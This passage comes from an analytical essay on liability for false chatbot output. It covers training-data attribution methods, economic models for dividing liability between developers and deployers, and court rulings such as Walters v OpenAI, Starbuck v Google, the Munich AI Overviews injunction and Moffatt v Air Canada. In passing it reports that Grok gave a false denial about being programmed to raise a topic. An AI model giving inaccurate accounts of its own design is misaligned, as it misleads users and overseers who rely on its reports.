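The argument works well for simple cases. If the pharmacy typed "10 ml" into a help article by mistake and the chatbot repeated it, the pharmacy should be responsible for the error. Other falsehoods are harder to trace, have several causes, or come from someone who could not have known they were false.

### Tracing a falsehood to its stage

The parts of a chatbot that a deployer adds are the easiest to test because an investigator can change them one at a time, as xAI did with the lines of Grok's prompt. *CARE* (2026), a method for improving customer-service agents by studying their failures, recommends replaying a failed conversation while varying the model, the instructions and the tools separately. A recent change to the instructions does not prove that they caused the failure. If the replays cannot isolate a cause, the failure keeps a "multi-cause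 or unknown" label.

Removing a training stage would mean retraining the model, so investigators usually compare versions instead. If the base model gives 5 ml and the fine-tuned model gives 10 ml, fine-tuning caused the change. If both give 10 ml, the base model already had the error, although the fine-tuner still passed it on. The comparison can be unreliable because a base model's output depends heavily on how the investigator words the passage it has to continue.

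In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025), Zhang, Du and colleagues propose an exact measure:

effect of a stage = Y(1) − Y(0)

Y(1) is how well the finished model does on a question, and Y(0) is how well it would have done if training had skipped that stage. The researchers estimated Y(0) without retraining, by recording every update to the weights and calculating how later updates carry its effect forward. They checked the estimates by retraining models with a stage left out. For a language model they fine-tuned in three stages to recognise toxic comments, the correlations between the estimated and retrained results were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97. For a model that classified photographs of faces, they ranged from 0.55 to 0.84.

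These results are encouraging for disputes between successive fine-tuners, but much less so for disputes about pre-training. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the estimate's error, but this limit grows exponentially with the number of training steps since the stage began. The method also needs complete training records, and it is not yet clear whether it can be used on large models.

The definition is also a problem. Pre-training has an enormous effect on every answer, true or false, because without it a model could not write a sentence. To assign blame, one would have to compare the pre-training the developer did with the pre-training it should have done, which requires a standard of proper training as well as a measurement of the training's effect.

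#### Looking for the source in the training text

If the training text is available, an investigator can search it for the falsehood. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's open models. It compares an answer with 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training and finds the stretches that appear there word for word. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, retrieves up to ten passages for each, and ranks the passages by relevance to the conversation. The search takes about four and a half seconds.

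Liu and colleagues warn that a match between an answer and a training passage is not evidence that the passage caused the answer. Finding "give 10 ml every six hours" in an old web page would show that the model could have learned the wrong dose there. A search that found no match would not rule out the training text as the source, because the model could have learned the dose from a page that worded it differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar weakness with computer code. Once the researchers renamed the variables, OLMoTrace fell well behind another method at finding the source of longer passages.

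Influence functions come closer to measuring causation. They estimate how an answer would change if the developer removed one training example and trained the model again. For a training example *z* and an answer *z′*, the standard formula is:

influence(*z*, *z′*) = ∇L(*z′*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L is the model's error. The gradient ∇L(*z*) describes how the error on *z* changes with each weight, and so how training on *z* would change the weights. H describes how these gradients change as the weights change. An example scores highly if, after the adjustment for H, training on it would change the weights in much the same way as training on the answer. H is too large to compute for a big model, so researchers use approximations.

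Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether high-scoring examples are the source of a model's factual knowledge. They trained small models, removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and trained again. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one half if that half was fairly rare. Going by the published percentages, their Wikipedia model got roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its text covered well right. The retrained model got only 261 of these wrong. It still got the rest right, perhaps by guessing from related text or because the filter had missed some sentences. Removing the sentences also corrected some other answers. For example, the model could name Prague as the Czech capital once Warsaw was no longer a competing answer.

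The researchers checked the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores for the facts the model did lose. At best, 26% of these sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, and with one method about two thirds mentioned only one half. Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that influence functions find relevant text on average, but warn that errors could lead to "unwarranted blame". Their largest models were trained on only 5.6 billion tokens, and larger models may behave differently. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) had also found, with a model of 8 billion weights, that the texts that state a fact are not always the ones that influence the answer, although the two became more alike as models improved.

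Several imperfect attribution methods are available, so a company could try them all and report only the one that clears it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) mentions this risk and cautions that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture. A court that hears such evidence should ask which other methods the company tried.

A pharmacy can find an error in its help articles in an afternoon, but nobody can yet reliably prove which pre-training text led a model to give a wrong dose, and outsiders usually cannot even search the training data. If liability depended on tracing an error to its source, deployers would pay more often than developers simply because their mistakes are easier to find. Developers would also have a reason to keep their training data secret.

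### When several parties cause one falsehood

Suppose that a base model tends to guess when it lacks a fact, that the pharmacy has no article about the syrup, and that together these faults produce a false dose in 30% of conversations (the figures here are invented). If the developer had trained the model to abstain, or if the pharmacy had written the article, the rate would have been 2%. Correcting either fault removes 28 percentage points of error, so the two effects add up to 56 points, although only 28 need explaining. Both faults therefore mattered, but the comparison doesn't establish what share of the error belongs to each company, and an equal split would be a convention.

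The opposite problem arises if the old article says 10 ml and the model also learned 10 ml in pre-training. Deleting the article wouldn't change the answer, because the model would still remember the dose, and correcting the model's memory wouldn't change it either, because the model would still read the article. A test that removes one source at a time would therefore count neither as a cause. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses such a test for documents and acknowledges that it counts a document as having no influence if the model would have given the same answer anyway. The broader test of Porter and colleagues counts both sources as causes, because either would have been enough alone.

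The second premise often fails because it assumes that a false output has one cause, at one stage. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* makes the same point about risks that arise when several companies' technologies interact, which may appear only once the product is in use. It suggests dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, so origin would be at most one of four factors.

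#### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote of "the problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The others were accepting bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it.

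*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) revisits these barriers for machine learning. The old excuse that bugs are inevitable has a modern counterpart in the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. This excuse is weak because the mathematical result behind it applies only to calibrated base models, and companies sell finished assistants.

Several companies often contribute to a language model's output. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, explain that companies used to build products themselves or assemble them from standalone components, but now often connect them to services that other companies continue to run and control. Each company's work depends on what the others do, and the connections keep changing. Many proposals for accountability, such as documenting a dataset or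 a model, deal with a single stage or organisation, so they can miss a fault that arises between two companies, such as when one company's model guesses because a page is missing from another's help centre.

This division of work also affects how engineers see their role. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often regarded the questions in ethical guidelines as outside their power, ability or responsibility. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus attribute this to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that other people can use without knowing how those parts work. Engineers therefore lack much of the knowledge they would need to feel responsible.

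*No One to Blame* (2026) goes further and lists nine conditions under which accountability for AI is impossible, including untraceable causes and responsibility spread across several organisations. This is too pessimistic about the syrup. Thompson thought individuals remain responsible for their own contributions, however many others took part. According to *What's my role?*, he also proposed extra bodies with a duty of oversight. The law can make a company pay without establishing which of its employees was at fault. A review on the legal website Jotwell of Cobbe and colleagues' paper mentions that the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for strict liability, which does not require fault, and for enterprise liability, which falls on the business as a whole.

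### Why causing a harm is not enough

The third premise is too broad. The parent helped cause the wrong answer by asking the question. So did a retired nurse whose accurate web page about an older, weaker syrup ended up in the training text, yet neither did anything wrong. People normally need a reason beyond causation to hold someone responsible, such as carelessness, an agreement, or a legal rule that makes those who run a risky activity pay for its accidents.

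A defender of the argument could still reply that it seems unfair to hold a company responsible for a falsehood it had no part in. Requiring causation is a good default for blame, but it is less convincing for compensation, which an insurer can pay without having caused the harm. It also does not cover prevention. For example, a pharmacist who notices a wrong dose in a chat log should correct it, no matter who introduced the error.

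A party whose component gave rise to a falsehood has a duty to explain what happened and to repair that component. This fits Cobbe and colleagues' view of accountability as an arrangement in which someone gives an account to a body that can impose consequences. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) recommends keeping records throughout a system's life so that such an account is possible. Who should have prevented the falsehood and who should pay for it also depend on other considerations.

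### Other grounds for responsibility

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. On this view, liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, wherever it began. The economist Steven Shavell analysed cases in which several parties can each reduce the harm. According to the summary of his work in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), any party that the rule leaves without liability in such cases is likely to invest too little in prevention.

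A serious objection is that the victim may be the one who can avoid a harm with the least effort. A parent can read the label on the bottle in a minute. But a thousand parents doing so would spend nearly 17 hours, while the pharmacy could correct its article in a minute. The comparison has to include everyone who would need to check, and also the parents who will forget. Courts will still find it hard to compare the costs of preventing harm when the evidence comes from companies that want to appear unable to help. To address this, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff later proposed holding liable the party best placed to compare the costs and letting that party decide what to do.

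**Knowledge of the context** is usually a reason to hold the deployer responsible. Only the pharmacy knows that it sells the syrup in two strengths and that most people who ask about it are parents. But a rule based on what each company actually knew would reward ignorance. A developer could avoid learning how customers use its model, and a pharmacy could leave its chat logs unread. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves mostly to protect commercial confidentiality, so some of the ignorance is a choice. The rule works better if it counts what a company could reasonably have found out and requires developers to pass on the weaknesses they know about.

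It also seems fair that those who profit from a chatbot should bear its losses, but profit is a better guide to who can afford to compensate victims than to who could have prevented the error. The Allen Institute gives its models away, and a small pharmacy may save only a few hours of staff time by using a chatbot. A liable company can also raise its prices, so that its customers pay in the end. Supporters can answer that spreading the loss is partly the purpose, because a small increase for every customer is easier to bear than a large loss for one family.

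Respect for people's choices is a good reason to let them take risks. This gives some support for making users bear the loss when they know that chatbots make mistakes, provided the warning is specific, the user has a practical alternative such as calling a pharmacist, and nobody else can be hurt. An adult who ignores such a warning about a film recommendation has little reason to object. But a parent who has read only a general warning does not know how often the chatbot gets children's doses wrong, and the child who swallows the medicine did not choose the risk.

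#### A duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the University of Oxford propose that providers of language models should have a duty to reduce "careless speech", meaning confident, plausible answers that contain errors, misleading references or one-sided information. Providers would also have to bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes. Much of the damage from careless speech is gradual and affects science, education and public debate, so there may be no single victim who can sue. The researchers found that European law contains only limited duties to tell the truth, most of which apply only to particular sectors.

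Such a duty would have an advantage over the argument from origin because it would not depend on tracing each falsehood to its source. But someone would have to decide what is true, and a government could use this power to suppress unwelcome opinions. That danger is real for political questions but small for facts such as the dose on a medicine's approved label. A narrow duty to test a model, disclose its error rates and train it to admit ignorance would avoid most of the problem. Deployers would still need a duty of their own, because a duty on providers would do little about the pharmacy's old article.

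### A worked example with two parties

A small calculation with invented figures shows why it matters how liability is divided. Suppose a chatbot's false answers will cause an expected harm of 100 in a year if nobody takes care. The developer can train the model to abstain more often, and the deployer can check its articles.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
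| Nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Developer only | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Deployer only | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| Both | 25 | 25 | 50 |

It is best for both to take care. If only one could, the deployer would be the better choice because its care prevents more harm, even though it costs more.

Suppose each company pays a fixed share of any harm, knows all these figures and wants to keep its own costs low. If the developer pays for all the harm, it takes care, because 10 + 60 is less than 100. The deployer pays for none of the harm, so it does not spend 15 on care, and the total cost is 70. If the deployer pays for all the harm, it takes care and the developer does not, for a total of 65.

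With an equal split, both the developer and the deployer take care. If the deployer is careful, the developer pays 10 + 12.5 = 22.5 with care and half of 50, or 25, without it. If the developer is careful, the deployer pays 15 + 12.5 = 27.5 with care and half of 60, or 30, without it. Each would also take care if the other did not.

Making the developer pay 80% of the losses and the deployer 20% works no better than making the developer pay for everything. If the developer is careful, the deployer would pay 20 if it also took care (15 for the care and 5 for its share of the losses), but only 12 if it did not (a fifth of 60). The deployer therefore takes no care, and the total is 70 again.

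| Developer's share of the harm | Developer takes care | Deployer takes care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | No | 70 |
| 80% | Yes | No | 70 |
| 50% | Yes | Yes | 50 |
| 0% | No | Yes | 65 |

More generally, when the deployer is careful, the developer's care prevents harm of 25 and costs 10, so it is worthwhile for the developer only if the developer bears more than 40% of the liability. When the developer is careful, the deployer's care prevents harm of 35 and costs 15, so the deployer must bear more than about 43%. Both therefore take care only if the developer's share is between 40% and about 57%. Sharing liability works only if each company's share is large enough to justify its own precautions.

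An equal split is not always best, either. If the two precautions mostly caught the same errors, so that harm of 45 remained when both companies took care, the total would be 45 + 25 = 70. The total would then be lower if the deployer acted alone.

#### Bargaining and fault

The initial division of liability matters much less if the companies can bargain cheaply, as the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960. If the developer is liable for everything, the deployer's care would save the developer 35 and cost the deployer 15, so both gain if the developer pays the deployer between 15 and 35 to take care. The total cost falls from 70 to 50 whatever price they agree on. If the deployer is liable for everything, it can pay the developer between 10 and 25 to take care.

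These bargains fail if lawyers and monitoring cost more than the gain, which is 20 in one case and 15 in the other. A large developer can put a standard clause in its contract with every customer, but it cannot easily check whether ten thousand small deployers keep their articles up to date. The maker of an open-weight model may have no contract with the deployer at all. The initial division of liability therefore matters most where the companies never deal with each other directly.

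A rule based on fault could also get both companies to act. Suppose a company that took its precaution pays nothing, and a careless one pays for all the harm. If the deployer is careful, the developer must either spend 10 on care or pay 50 in damages. If the developer is careful, the deployer must either spend 15 on care or pay 60 in damages. Both therefore take care, but the victims bear the remaining harm of 25, and a court has to find out who was careful. None of these calculations depends on the stage at which the falsehood began.

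### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Regulators can also set safety standards before any harm occurs, and they must choose which companies to regulate. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari first modelled the relationship between a generalist, which builds a general-purpose model, and one or more specialists, which adapt it to a particular field, in *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023). The companies agree how to share the revenue before either invests. A specialist may then improve the general-purpose model, sell it unchanged, or stay out of the market.

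The same researchers added a regulator in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In the simplest version, safety is a single number, and the game has five steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The companies agree on the generalist's share of the revenue, δ.
3. The generalist brings the model to safety level β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀².
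4. The specialist raises it to β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)².
5. The product earns revenue of rβ₁, and the companies divide it.

Either company can withdraw, in which case both earn nothing. The squared costs mean that each further improvement is more expensive than the last.

Suppose that c₀, c₁ and r are all 1 and the companies share the revenue equally. Without regulation, the generalist brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Requiring the specialist to reach 0.49 would lower safety, even though the product already exceeds that level. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 with or without its help, so it stops investing in safety and still collects half of the revenue. The specialist does all the safety work and stops at 0.49.

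The profits below follow from the model's formulas.

| Minimum safety | Generalist's level | Final level | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the generalist and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety from 0.50 to that minimum, so a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. A minimum of 0.50 or more cannot reduce safety, because the specialist has to reach at least that level to sell the product. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, some weak rule on the specialist alone will reduce safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. The range of harmful rules is wider when the generalist's share is larger.

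Regulating both companies can increase safety as well as profits. The companies would not reach this higher level of safety by agreement alone, because once the generalist has invested, the specialist can earn more by doing less than it promised. Regulation makes the promise credible, which may help explain why some companies ask for it. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 games in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety. They again found that some weak rules backfired and that some rules on both companies left the two better off.

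The mechanism resembles the one in the worked example, where a company without liability does nothing. But the generalist in this model does less than it would have done with no rule, which is a stronger reason not to regulate deployers alone. A weak rule on false output might require pharmacies' chatbots to stay below a lenient error rate. The base model's developer could then cut back its work on abstention and leave the pharmacies to meet the limit.

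No one has shown that this has happened, and the result depends on several assumptions:

- **Each company knows the other's costs, and the regulator can measure safety.** In practice, a regulator would find it difficult to measure how often a chatbot misleads people.
- **The specialist can replace the generalist's work.** A pharmacy can add documents and checks, but it cannot retrain a closed model to recognise what it does not know.
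- **The specialist never makes the model less safe.** Fine-tuning for warmth made models less accurate in the Oxford experiments, so this is not always true.
- **Safer products earn more.** Customers may pay for accuracy they can see, but many never learn that an answer was false.

Both results depend on the last assumption. If customers cannot recognise false answers, neither company earns anything by preventing them, so in the model neither would invest in safety without regulation. A weak rule could not reduce safety, because there would be none without the rule, but a strict rule would no longer pay for itself through higher revenue. The model is therefore more useful for errors that customers notice, such as a wrong closing time, than for errors they may miss, such as a plausible but wrong dose.

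## How courts have assigned liability for false output

Courts ask whether the claimant can prove each part of a legal claim against a particular defendant, and they rarely investigate which stage of training produced a falsehood. Most of the important cases so far concern defamation, meaning false statements that damage somebody's reputation. In others, a customer or patient relied on a false answer.

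Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot falsely tells a customer that a local doctor, Anna Berg, lost her licence for selling prescriptions, and Berg sues. The law differs between countries and American states, but she will usually face four questions.

| Question | What Berg has to show | Whose conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who published the statement? | The defendant communicated it to somebody other than Berg. | The deployer that displayed it, the developer whose model generated it, or a customer who passed it on |
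| Would a reader take it as fact? | A reasonable reader would understand it as a factual claim about her. | The deployer, through its presentation and warnings, and the user, through what he or she already knew |
| Was the defendant at fault? | The defendant was careless or, if Berg is a public figure in the United States, acted with "actual malice". | Anyone who could have known of the falsehood and prevented it |
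| Did it do damage? | She lost patients or suffered distress, unless the law presumes harm. | The people who believed it and acted on it |

The US Supreme Court requires public figures who sue for defamation to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Courts look for this knowledge in the people who run the model, not in the model itself.

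### A reader who did not believe the claim

In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. After more requests, it produced a summary that falsely said Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the claim was false, and he never published it.

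Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It ruled on three grounds, which *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) describes as independent.

The output did not count as a statement of fact. Under Georgia law, the test is whether a reader could reasonably have understood the words "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff" (quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). Riehl had seen OpenAI's warnings, had received invented answers before, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information, so the court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have believed the output without checking it. A first-time user might well have believed the same words, so on this reasoning a developer's liability can depend on how experienced the user is.

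Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent because it had released a model it knew would hallucinate. The court answered that this rule would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which would be strict liability rather than negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and he had not rebutted OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts against hallucination as "industry-leading".

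The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the order at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. He sees a problem with measuring OpenAI against its industry, because a company of its size more or less sets the standard itself, and smaller developers may struggle to meet it. But a claimant in 2026 would have better evidence than Walters did. Published tests now compare how often different models give wrong answers, and the answer-twice check that Kalai and colleagues tried removes many of the errors. A claimant could ask why a developer had not used a similar check on accusations of crime.

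Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance, which seems right. The only person who read the story soon established that it was false and never published it, so the court did not have to decide what a developer owes someone who loses a job because of a hallucination.

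### A claimant who had complained for two years

Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, brought a stronger case against Google in Delaware in October 2025. He had already sued Meta over similar output and settled. Google instead tried to have the case dismissed (Feiner), but on 24 July 2026 Judge Adams (2026) let *Starbuck v. Google LLC* proceed.

At this stage a Delaware court takes the factual allegations as true and decides only whether the claimant could conceivably win, so the ruling does not find Google liable. Starbuck listed 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including false reports that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record, and that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He alleged that the sources were invented too. Google did not argue that any of the statements were true.

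Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the false statements about him. He had mentioned two unnamed people who asked him about such claims. He also relied on an answer from Google's AI that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him. Adams accepted that this number might be correct because nothing in the record ruled it out. It is probably another hallucination, since a language model has no count of its past conversations unless somebody gives it one.

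Starbuck supported his claim of actual malice partly with an output that attributed the falsehoods to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines this use of a chatbot's output as evidence against the company that made it. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence. The theory deserves little weight at trial unless documents or engineers support it, because a chatbot's output about its own design can be false. Grok, for example, produced a false denial that anyone had programmed it to bring up South Africa.

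His complaints to Google are much better evidence. He raised the problem publicly in December 2023, when a Google employee contacted him, and again in February 2024. He wrote to Google's legal department in July and August 2025, and all 22 outputs came after those letters.

Complaints matter because a public figure has to prove that the company at least knew a statement was probably false. Walters could show only that OpenAI knew its model sometimes made mistakes, not that anyone there could have known this particular answer would probably be false. If a model gets one answer in fifty wrong, any given answer is probably correct. But once a company learns from complaints that its model keeps inventing crimes for one named person, it has reason to expect the next answer about that person to be false.

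Even then, American law requires the claimant to prove actual malice by the people responsible for the publication. A lawyer's knowledge of a complaint cannot be combined with the work of an engineer who never saw it to meet that requirement. Google objected that Starbuck had written to its lawyers instead of its engineers. Adams declined to rule out that the legal department shared responsibility for policing the output, and noted that creating and managing such tools is a team effort. Starbuck will need evidence to overcome this problem of many hands inside a single company. He will also have to show what his letters contained, because neither side gave them to the court.

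### Whether Google answers for Gemma

Some of Starbuck's claims concern Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. The opinion calls Gemma a chatbot and groups it with Google's other products under the name "Google AI". That description was enough for a ruling on whether the case could go ahead, but it leaves out that people can download Gemma and run it without Google, which is the feature that matters most for liability.

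Google has reportedly argued that the disputed outputs resulted from the misuse of developer tools, according to Particle.news' *Google Moves to Dismiss Robby Starbuck Defamation Suit Over AI Outputs*. This argument is about how Starbuck obtained the outputs. It would not settle who is responsible if another firm builds a public chatbot on Gemma, so it helps to consider who would be running the model:

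- If Google runs Gemma on its own website, it delivers the words to the reader, as it does with Gemini. The fact that the weights are also public makes no difference.
- If another company runs Gemma in its product, that company delivers the words. Google supplied a model that made them likely, but it did not choose the product, the prompt or the audience.
- If someone runs Gemma on a laptop and reads the answer alone, it is hard to say that anyone has published it, apart from the argument that Google did so by releasing the weights. If the user then posts the answer online, the user has clearly published it.

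Starbuck's argument from notice is also weaker when people run their own copies of a model. Adams described a scenario that would support actual malice, in which the responsible people at Google knew of the falsehoods and took no corrective action "even while they could do so". Google cannot correct those copies. In November 2025 it withdrew Gemma from its AI Studio website after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented an accusation of sexual assault against her, but the copies people had already downloaded stayed in use.

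A court could still hold the maker of an open-weight model to a duty of care before release, for example to test whether the model falsely accuses real people of crimes. It could also expect the maker to fix the next version. The maker is able to do both, but it could not meet a duty to stop every downloaded copy from repeating a falsehood.

### AI Overviews as Google's own words

A German court ruled more firmly against Google, partly because the claimants asked only for an injunction. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview at the top of the results began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious practices such as subscription traps, and falsely linked it to other companies.

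On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich barred Google from repeating most of these statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026). Under the German rules the publisher relied on, a party that directly causes an unlawful interference must stop it even if it was not at fault, so the court did not need to consider what anyone at Google knew. A claim for damages would normally require fault.

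Google argued that it was only passing on what other websites said, and that German law makes search engines act only after notice of an obvious violation. Germany's highest civil court had limited their duties in 2018 because nobody can check the whole web and people need search engines to use it. The Munich court gave several reasons why an AI Overview is different:

- It presents an answer in its own words and its own order, with headings and advice, and does not merely list links.
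- It contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The page it cited first was a law firm's warning about another business and did not mention the publisher at all.
- Google can check an overview by comparing it with the pages behind it, without contacting their owners.
- People can use a search engine perfectly well without AI summaries.

The court also pointed out that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, as it argued, nobody would be liable for a falsehood that takes some research to expose. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, because they had never made the false claim.

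Google did win on two points. The overview's mention of a debt collector was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof onto Google, and the publisher had not shown it to be false. Another statement did not appear in the overview, and readers could at most have inferred it. German law holds a speaker responsible for an implied claim only if readers must draw it from the text, so users remain responsible for some of what they infer from an answer.

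*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as highly unusual. The theory may be rejected on appeal, which Google said it would file, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (12 June 2026). The ruling also came from an interim proceeding, which cannot reach Germany's highest civil court, so a nationally authoritative answer will need an ordinary lawsuit.

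In September 2025, a court in Hamburg also barred xAI from spreading a false statement by Grok about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. According to SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, the Munich ruling and another German decision share the principle that a provider loses most or all of the special protection search engines enjoy when its AI output looks like its own statement. Claims about AI answers can also concern trade marks and unfair competition, as in LG Berlin II (2026), where a perfume distributor sued over AI-generated search content about imitation scents.

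### An airline bound by its chatbot

The clearest ruling against a deployer, and one of the smallest, concerned a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page where the airline stated the opposite. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline refused the discount.

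In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. To prove this claim, which has different elements from defamation, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly gave them false information, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The link to the correct page did not help the airline, because Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88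 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The tribunal's reasoning fits the pharmacy well. If the pharmacy's chatbot quotes a customer a price that contradicts the price list, the customer can argue that both come from the pharmacy. The tribunal did not ask how the airline's chatbot worked or who had built it, and it is unclear whether the chatbot used a language model. The tribunal could decide the case without this information because the airline was speaking about its own fares.

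*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a limited precedent because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and Air Canada did not produce the contract terms that it said would have protected it. The subtitle of PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), "You Own What Your Chatbot Says", is a fair summary of the case but too broad as a general rule, since OpenAI won against Walters.

By contrast, China's Hangzhou Internet Court did not hold a company to its chatbot's promise, in a decision reported in January 2026. A user named Liang had asked the chatbot about a university, and it gave false details of a campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot offered him 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The court rejected his claim, holding that an AI system cannot make a binding promise, that the company had not adopted this one, and that users must prove fault. The company had warned users about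 errors and taken reasonable steps to reduce them.

The two results can be reconciled on their facts. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own terms, and Moffatt spent money relying on that description. Liang received an absurd offer from a general-purpose assistant and could not show that relying on it caused a loss.

### What a warning achieves

The courts treated warnings differently mainly because they had different facts before them. In Walters's case, the evidence established what Riehl had seen and that he understood it. Adams had no such evidence about the people who read the claims about Starbuck, and refused to assume that Google's disclaimer had reached them or to guess what it said.

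The Munich ruling did not quite decide that a disclaimer is insufficient, though it is sometimes read that way. LG München I found that the overview contained no indication that it might be unreliable. The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew that they should. A speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if further research would show that it is false, and German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines that make sense without the article. The court added that the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link. A prominent warning inside the overview might have led to a different result, though the court's other reasons would still apply.

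A warning also has a different effect in each type of claim. Berg never used the pharmacy's chatbot or agreed to its terms, so the warning cannot take away her rights by contract. It can help the pharmacy only by changing how readers understand the statement about her. A customer who takes the wrong dose did see the warning, so the pharmacy could argue that the customer was careless to rely on the chatbot.

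AEI, an American think tank, expects the Walters decision to encourage companies to be open about their products' faults. OpenAI's terms already tell users to evaluate output for accuracy. Goldman, however, concludes that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, this kind of lawsuit is over. The experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed are evidence against giving general warnings that much weight. A court should therefore have evidence that an answer's readers doubted it, as the Walters court had for Riehl, before treating a general disclaimer as proof that nobody would believe the answer.

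### What a company must do after a complaint

Once a company receives a complaint, it knows about the alleged error, and several of the rulings depended partly on how the company reacted. The publisher in Munich sent Google a formal letter on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address and referred the publisher to an online form, which the publisher filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

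LG München I left open whether Google has to check an overview only once somebody complains, because Google had received complaints and had still not compared its text with the sources. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, but the court still granted the injunction because Google had not given a binding promise to stop and could not guarantee that the old text would never return.

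That uncertainty is a problem for anyone who runs a language model. A newspaper can delete a false sentence, but after a developer retrains a model or adds a filter, the same falsehood may still come back in other words or in answer to another question. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to produce certain names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false claims about him. Blocking a name is easy and reliable, but it also prevents true answers about that person and everyone else with the same name.

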